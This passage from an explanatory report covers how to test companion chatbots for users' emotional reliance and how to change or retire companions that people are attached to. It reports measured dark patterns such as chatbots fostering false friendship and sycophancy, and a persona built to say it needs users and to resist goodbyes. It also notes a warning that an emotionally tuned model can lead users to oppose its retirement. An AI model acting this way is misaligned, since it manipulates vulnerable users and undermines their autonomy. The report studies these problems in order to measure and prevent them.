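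A higher boundary score isn't always better. The warm but bounded reply to "you're the only one who understands me" ended with a question, which INTIMA might count as prolonging the conversation. The cold reply would score well. The benchmark is most useful for comparing two versions of one product, as long as someone reads the replies that changed.

The other benchmark, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), is now mostly of historical interest. It tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 660 messages designed to provoke six dark patterns. On average, 48% of replies showed the pattern being tested. For "user retention", which means fostering a false sense of friendship, the average was 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. For sycophancy, it was only 13%. Some of the six patterns, such as favouring the company's own brand, have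 little to do with reliance, and an app that sells friendship would score badly on user retention almost by definition.

Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their models. A companion's developers can test them, and they should send every test message through the finished product, with its persona and memory switched on. If a forbidden behaviour never appears in 3,000 replies, the team can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 under the same conditions. That test would cost the invented app about $3 in computing. But the app sends 38.5 million replies a month, so a behaviour that occurs in one in 1,000 replies would still appear 38,500 times a month.

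### Why single messages miss reliance

Emotional reliance is a change in someone's life, such as spending fewer evenings with friends, so it can't be seen in a single reply. "Come and tell me about it whenever you like" is a kind reply on the first evening, but it may add to the user's reliance after ninety evenings in a row.

Single-message tests also don't capture how a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has told it before. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Small Talk* by having a language model play users who confided in four chatbots in a set order. Some moved from small talk to vulnerability, some went the other way, and others stayed at one level. The researchers then sent the same messages after each of these histories and scored the replies on 26 behaviours, including those from INTIMA.

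The history made a statistically significant difference in 119 of 832 comparisons, or 14.3%. It most often affected whether the chatbot accepted the user's account of events or questioned it. The amount of confiding seemed to matter more than the order. When users confided more deeply and for longer, 20% of comparisons differed, whereas rearranging the same disclosures changed about 1% or fewer.

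Some effects also lasted after the user stopped confiding. After four more turns of shallow conversation, 30 of 38 differences were still detectable, though the typical one had shrunk to 58% of its original size. In one example, a user had told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and later mentioned needing to find a project document. The model warned that searching might trigger another attack. A user could find that warning thoughtful or intrusive, but Kwok and colleagues did not ask real users. A test that starts a new conversation for each message would miss this kind of lasting effect.

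Their experiment covered single conversations, so it can't show what happens over weeks. There is evidence that stored memories make chatbots more sycophantic, which suggests that a longer history could have a stronger effect.

### Simulating a month

A team can extend this method by having a language model play users for a simulated month, with the date advancing and the chatbot's memory and notifications switched on. One simulated user might be recently widowed, another might want a romance, and a third might mostly chat about football. On days 1, 10 and 30, each sends the same message: "My sister's invited me for the weekend, but I'd rather stay in and talk to you." If the chatbot encourages the visit on day 1 but is glad to have the user stay in on day 30, the team has found a fault that a single-message test would miss. Comparing these replies with those sent to the football fan helps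 show whether the change happened because users confided in the chatbot.

The month should include ordinary days. Kwok and colleagues compared eight models with human supporters and found that, for several behaviours, the models differed most consistently from the humans when the user stepped back from confiding. People tended to move on, while a model might keep reassuring someone who was now talking about a budget.

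OpenAI makes some of its tests harder by starting from very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly. This is worth copying, because a new version of a companion will have to continue conversations in which the old version said "I need you".

A hundred simulated users, each receiving 20 replies a day for 30 days, would need 60,000 replies. Those would cost the invented app $60 in computing, plus the cost of the simulated users and the grading. Having people read a sample would cost more. The main weakness is that simulated users have no friends to neglect, so the test can show how the chatbot treats a dependent person but not whether it makes anyone dependent.

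### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's emotional reliance category covers signs that a person is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. In October 2025, along with its estimate for weekly users, the company reported that 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened attachment. It also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

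OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, gives the first scores. The share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations rose from 50.7% in the August version of ChatGPT's default model to 97.6% in the October version. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any different model might have done somewhat better. OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory replies in real use had fallen by about 80%. Neither result shows whether fewer people relied on ChatGPT, because both measure only its replies.

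OpenAI has since added simulated users who adapt to the model's replies and try to draw out bad ones. These are the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, with a separate test of difficult cases involving teenagers:

| Model | Acceptable replies to simulated users | Acceptable replies, teen test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 92.7% |
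| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 92.7% |

The share of unacceptable replies on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% for the June model to 3.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the two models as largely comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 50 replies would rise from 42% to 86%. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the real chances lower, but a team should still count failed conversations as well as failed replies.

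The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna did about as well as their predecessors with simulated users. More cards have followed, including OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. Scores have moved in both directions within months, so a company that rents one of these models should check the card for the exact version it uses and also test its own product.

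### The small release and the long follow-up

A small release is good for finding obvious faults but, like the A/B test of the warmer companion, will probably be too small to detect a rise in reliance. The team should use it to read conversations, collect complaints and check that the chatbot behaves as it did in the simulations.

Measuring reliance takes longer and should focus on heavy users. The team could recruit 1,000 people from the 10% of users who chat most, randomly keep half on the old version, and survey everyone at the start and after one, three and six months. The survey should cover time with other people, sleep and failed attempts to cut down on chatting. Asking about in-person contact from the start would show whether it fell, which the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues could not show.

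The team should pay people to answer and keep surveying those who leave the app. If people dropped out at the rate seen in that study, only 370 would remain. The team should also ask whether people use other chatbots, since someone who has halved their use of the app may have moved to a competitor.

### When four flags in five are wrong

A team may also want software that reads conversations and flags reliant users. Suppose 500 of the hypothetical app's 100,000 weekly users are reliant, and the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

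| | Reliant | Not reliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 flags, about 18%, are correct. The detector's maker could truthfully call it 98% accurate, but software that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate. A buyer should ask what share of flags are correct among users like its own.

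The team can still use the flags to estimate how many people are reliant if it knows the detector's error rates. It subtracts the 2% false-alarm rate from the 2.44% of users flagged, then divides by 0.88, the difference between the 90% of reliant users and the 2% of non-reliant users that the detector flags. This gives 0.5%, or 500 people. But if the detector really flags 2.2% of non-reliant users and the team still assumes 2%, it will estimate about 730 people, and reliance will seem to have risen by nearly half when it hasn't changed. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its own figures. It did not publish error rates with its 0.15% estimate, and a detector that wrongly flagged 0.15% of users would produce that figure even if nobody was attached.

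Because a flag has only an 18% chance of being right, the team should act on it only in ways that would not harm the other 82% of flagged users. The app could stop showing flagged users upgrade offers, ask on a settings screen whether they would like a daily cap, or invite them to take part in the long follow-up. If an action is good for everyone, the team may not need the detector. The team should not lock accounts, make the companion colder, tell people they are dependent or contact their families because of a flag. The chatbot should respond at once to an explicit statement about suicide, whether or not the detector has flagged the user.

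A second check would make a larger share of the flags correct. If all 2,440 people answered a questionnaire that identified 80% of the reliant ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, 360 flags would be correct and 199 wrong, or 64% correct. That is accurate enough to offer someone a conversation with a trained person, which they can decline. The team should delete flags after a few weeks, since a label such as "dependent" could later pass to a buyer, as Character.AI's risk scores might.

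### Classifiers, questionnaires and logs

The detector above is a conversation classifier. A questionnaire is validated when researchers have checked it against other evidence of what it is meant to measure.

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation classifier | Picks up what people write, but misses their life outside the app | Poor, because software reads intimate chats | Train the chatbot to avoid the phrases it detects, or move the threshold |
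| Validated questionnaire | Closest to the meaning of reliance, but depends on who answers and how honestly | Better, because people choose what to disclose | Ask just after a pleasant chat, or survey only those who stay |
| Usage logs | Precise about time, weak on reliance | Best if the team keeps only times and counts, though these can reveal sleepless nights | Redefine a session, or ignore use of other apps |

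The questionnaire should be the main measure of reliance, even though existing questionnaires have not closely matched young adults' own accounts of dependence. Logs can help the team choose whom to survey. A classifier is most useful for checking the chatbot's messages, because detecting whether the chatbot resisted a goodbye is easier than judging whether a user is dependent, and it doesn't require labeling anyone.

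### What should stop a launch

The team should agree on its reasons for stopping before it sees any results. For a companion, any of these should be enough:

- A forbidden behaviour appears more often than the limit in the finished product, even if the underlying model passes.
- Replies get worse as the simulated month goes on.
- The team can't rule out a rise in reliance above its limit, particularly among heavy users.
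- A tester objects in writing and nobody has answered the objection.
- Two kinds of test disagree and nobody can explain why.

In August 2026, OpenAI got conflicting results from two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. In conversations with simulated users about self-harm, 90.1% of the model's replies were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the June model, a statistically significant drop. A live experiment found no increase in bad replies, and OpenAI released the model while promising to investigate the disparity. The live result may be the better guide, because the simulated users are unusually difficult. But dangerous replies are rare in ordinary use, so a live experiment can easily miss an increase. I would have wanted OpenAI to explain the disparity before releasing the model.

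The power to stop a launch should belong to a named person whose pay and promotion don't depend on growth. They should be able to act on judgement as well as numbers, since the testers who doubted GPT-4o's April 2025 update had only a feeling that something was off. Only the chief executive should be able to overrule them, with written reasons that an auditor can read later. Someone with the power to stop launches may block too many, because nobody blames them for a product that never appears. To limit that risk, they should have to give their reasons within a week and say what evidence would change their mind. During the small release, any tester should be able to pause the new version for a day.

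Outside auditors can learn a lot without the company's help. Rauh and colleagues used factory-reset phones and new accounts, and returned to each app after 4 and 25 hours away to see what it had sent. Two people independently reviewed the recordings from the later stages. An auditor studying reliance could keep such accounts active for six months, because a companion chatbot may respond differently to long-term users than to new ones.

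Outsiders can't see how many users are reliant or which versions the company rejected. An auditor with legal access, which California's new law may eventually provide, should ask for the list of forbidden behaviours with the date of each change, the results for heavy users, and every overruled objection. The auditor should also draw the sample of transcripts, with names removed and users' permission, because the audit is worth little if the company chooses which ones the auditor reads.

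## Changing or withdrawing a companion people rely on

Even a team that blocks bad launches will find some faults only after people have used a companion for months. By then, the users harmed most by the design may also be the most attached to the companion. If the invented app's companion has been telling users it needs them, the team should make it stop. But someone who has heard "I need you" every night for a year will notice the change, and may conclude that the companion no longer cares.

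### Why an update can feel like losing a person

A companion can keep its name, face and stored memories through an update and still seem like someone else. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, call this identity discontinuity. They draw on earlier research which found that people rely more on moral character and personality than on memory when judging whether someone is still the same person. When a team moves a companion to a new model, preserving its personality, such as its warmth, may therefore matter more than preserving its memories.

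In one study, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things for good. Expected mourning averaged 64 out of 100 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. In a separate experiment, 302 companion users imagined an update. Expected mourning averaged 14 if nothing changed, 21 if the companion only got better at understanding language, and 40 if it could talk to 8,000 other people at once and be in love with 600 of them. So even a technical improvement can hurt users if it changes what the relationship seems to be. These are predictions, though, and people often overestimate how badly a loss will affect them.

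Users also disagree about what has happened. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of companion loss as China brought in new national rules, cites research in which some people saw the loss as a deletion, others as a departure or a death. A cheerful upgrade notice would be inappropriate for someone who thinks their partner has died.

### Replika removes erotic roleplay

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay, a feature it had sold to Replika subscribers, worldwide and without warning. It was responding to the Italian regulator's order, which cited reports that minors could reach sexual content, and it also tightened its age checks. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Many users felt that their partner had rejected them, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

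De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. Much of that increase came from people posting four times as often, but the share of posts that were negative also rose by about 11 percentage points. Over the same weeks of 2022, that share had fallen slightly. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total.

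Two of the researchers checked the software's labels by reading 100 posts it had classed as sad. They found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion. Some users were clearly grieving, but fewer than the labels suggested, and people who post about Replika are probably more devoted to it than most users. Many were also angry customers, and mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321, which is unsurprising given that a lifetime subscription cost $300.

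On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Luka let users return to their original companion, but only if they had joined before 1 February. Its chief executive said the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". The compromise was reasonable because it repaired existing relationships without starting new ones of the same kind, although it also kept the old design for the people most attached to it.

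The option to go back to the earlier version seems to help only partly. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 companion users to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Mourning averaged 51 without the option and 39 with it. When the companion had not changed, offering the option raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. A team should offer the option after a large change, but not with every minor update.

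### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without notice, removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers regained access. OpenAI may have set this limit because running an old model costs money, but it meant that some people who were grieving for GPT-4o had to pay to get it back.

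Users who protested under the tag #keep4o expressed grief, but also raised practical complaints and questions about their rights. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal attachment in 27% of them. Only 6% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Some people had built their work around how GPT-4o behaved and were angry at losing it overnight. Another user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and others who complained about GPT-5's reasoning. In a much larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), about 10% of posts concerned users' rights and how companies or governments should govern AI. Other posts discussed notice periods and whether the replacement was ready.

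OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work and preferred its conversational style. It argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had now made retiring it practical, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. Fortune reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

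The 0.1% figure makes the loss look smaller than it was. With 800 million users, it means 800,000 people. Most users also couldn't choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in 20 subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure also doesn't measure how much each person would mind losing the model.

OpenAI retired one of the replacements, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so anyone who had settled on it after losing GPT-4o had to move again within four weeks. Programmers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models, but few people who had simply liked talking to GPT-4o would have known how to set it up that way.

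There was also a safety case for retiring GPT-4o, which had received a sycophantic update in April 2025. If OpenAI considered the remaining version harmful to attached users, it should have told them so. Low usage is a poor explanation for people who still talk to the model every day.

### Character.AI faces closure

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, its users faced losing every character. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026), citing the company's legal filings, reports about 12 million monthly users who spent around two hours a day on the platform. The Chinese-language analysis of the company's finances reported more users and shorter use.

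The same day, the company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform was still running and that it hoped to find a buyer. If no suitable bid came, it would wind the platform down. Subscriptions and billing would continue for now, and the company intended to warn subscribers before any change affecting paid features. It linked to support resources and reminded users that they could export their data or delete their accounts.

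This was better than saying nothing, because users learned the worst case immediately and had seven weeks before the auction to save their chats. But the company promised no minimum period between a failed sale and a shutdown, and it promised a warning only to subscribers, who were a small minority of users. The only support it offered was a link, which is little help to someone who can't face looking for a counsellor.

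The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, posted on 5 November, gave users until 18 November to file a written objection to the sale with a court in Delaware and send copies to several sets of lawyers. Few people would probably do that to keep a character.

Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, adults will keep their characters and histories if the court approves the sale, but teenagers' accounts will not transfer. Teenagers who want to keep old chats would presumably need to export them before the sale closes.

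Many of those teenagers had already lost open-ended chat in November 2025. In WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*, 13-year-old Olga Lopez said, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, an expert said the abrupt loss "could be a vulnerable time". The California Department of Public Health published *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) on 24 November, the day before the cut-off. It would have helped more several weeks earlier, when the company announced the change.

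### How to make the change

No published trial appears to have compared ways of withdrawing a companion, so a team has to rely on these cases and on judgement.

A **gradual change** gives people time to adjust. Reducing access in steps, as Character.AI did with teenagers' chat time, is easy to explain. Slowly changing a personality is riskier, because a companion that becomes a little less warm each week may seem to be losing interest, and the user may wonder what they did wrong. The team can remove a single behaviour, such as the companion's claims that it needs the user, in one step and leave the rest of the character unchanged.

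**Notice** lets people save their chats, arrange other company and say goodbye. The companion app Dot gave its users a month when it closed in 2025, and Futurism's *Farewell, My Beloved* quotes its founders as wanting to allow "some time to say goodbye". But notice may make people sadder as the end approaches, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. It also keeps a bad design running for longer and gives protesters time to organise. A month seems a sensible default for a full withdrawal. Less than a week is too short even for saving chats, since OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says an export can take seven days to arrive.

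A team should offer users an **export of memories**, because they wrote half of the conversation. An export costs the company little, and a good one would include the character's description and saved notes as well as the chats. Users can't talk to a file of old messages, though, and those who load it into another chatbot may not recognise the result. Those who do recognise it may have moved their dependence to a less careful company. Even so, withholding people's own words to wean them off a product would be hard to defend.

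**Continued access for existing users**, which Luka restored when it reversed its change, prevents the most grief and stops the old design from attracting new people. The company then has to keep paying for the old model and keep it safe. It should set an end date and check on these users until then, since they are the most likely to be reliant. Companies already do this kind of thing for business customers. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period. People losing a confidant have at least as good a claim to a few extra weeks as an organisation finishing a project.

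**Referral to human support** matters most for a small number of people, but the team can't reliably identify them, so it should offer support to everyone. If 150 users of the invented app accepted a half-hour call with a trained person, the calls would take 75 hours, which even a small company could arrange once. The same page should list a crisis line, but most grieving users aren't in crisis and may only want to tell someone what they have lost.

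For the invented app's needy companion, the notice might read:

> "From 1 March, Robin will no longer say that it needs you or is hurt when you leave. We should not have built it to say those things, because they put pressure on people. Robin's name, memories and sense of humour will stay the same."

Like other notices, this should come from the app, since some users would hear a plea for rescue if Robin announced the change.

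### When a safety fix should come without notice

A team should change a companion immediately if waiting would probably do more harm than the shock of a sudden change. Suppose one reply in a million from the invented app encourages self-harm. At 38.5 million replies a month, giving users a month's notice would allow about 38 more such replies, which a smoother transition doesn't justify. The companion's claims to need the user do harm more slowly, so one more week of them after a year adds little.

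A company making an urgent change may be justified in skipping advance notice, but it should still explain the change. Luka could not check users' ages in February 2023, so it had a good case for switching off sexual content for everyone until it could. But it had no good reason to leave customers unsure why their companions had changed or how long the change would last. An urgent fix should also be as narrow as possible. Replika users who had never paid for erotic roleplay complained that their companions' personalities had changed too.

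OpenAI had less excuse for withdrawing GPT-4o abruptly in August 2025. It brought the model back within a day, which showed that it did not consider the model too dangerous to leave running for another month. A harmful design is easiest to correct early, before many people can become attached to it. OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic update that April was more defensible for this reason, since that version was only days old.

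### Whether protest shows value or reliance

Protesters may be defending something that improves their lives, something they can't stop using, or both. Their grief alone doesn't show which, because people also grieve for friends who were good for them. The volume of complaints doesn't show it either. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users furious about advertisements, usage limits and a smaller choice of models, which could anger customers of any app.

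*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That is possible, and it is a reason not to let protesters alone decide. But if a company treats every objection as proof of dependence, users have no way to show that it made the product worse.

The same paper compares several generations of GPT models and disputes the complaint that the newer ones had less empathy. If it is right, the protesters were wrong about empathy, but they may have lost something a clinical rating wouldn't measure, such as a shared joke or a familiar way of being teased. A team could learn more by letting attached users talk to both versions without telling them which is which. If they can't tell the two apart, the announcement probably upset them more than the change in replies. If they prefer the old version, the team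 still has to find out whether they prefer it because it helps them more or because it flatters them more.

Evidence about people's lives is more useful than their ratings of the chatbot:

| Evidence | Suggests real value | Suggests reliance |
|---|---|---|
| What users miss | A particular benefit, such as better fiction or practice for hard conversations | Being able to get through an evening |
| Before the change | They saw other people as often as ever | They had dropped friends or sleep, or had tried and failed to cut down |
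| Three months later | They are lonelier and have found nothing to replace it | They sleep better or see more people |

When a change isn't urgent, the team can collect this evidence by staggering the change across users. It could recruit 500 attached users, switch a random half now and the rest after three months, and survey everyone throughout about loneliness, sleep and time with others. That is enough people to detect a difference of about d = 0.25, roughly the relief from a single session in the early loneliness experiments. The first week's answers will be of little use, because losing a good companion and giving up a bad habit both hurt at first.

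Many users will probably show signs of both. A housebound man, for example, may have stopped answering his brother's calls because of the companion, but may also have nobody else to talk to at midnight. The team should remove the pressure to stay, keep the warmth, and let him use the old version for longer if he wants to. The team should also survey users who never protested, because those who are relieved that the companion has stopped pleading with them are unlikely to campaign about it.
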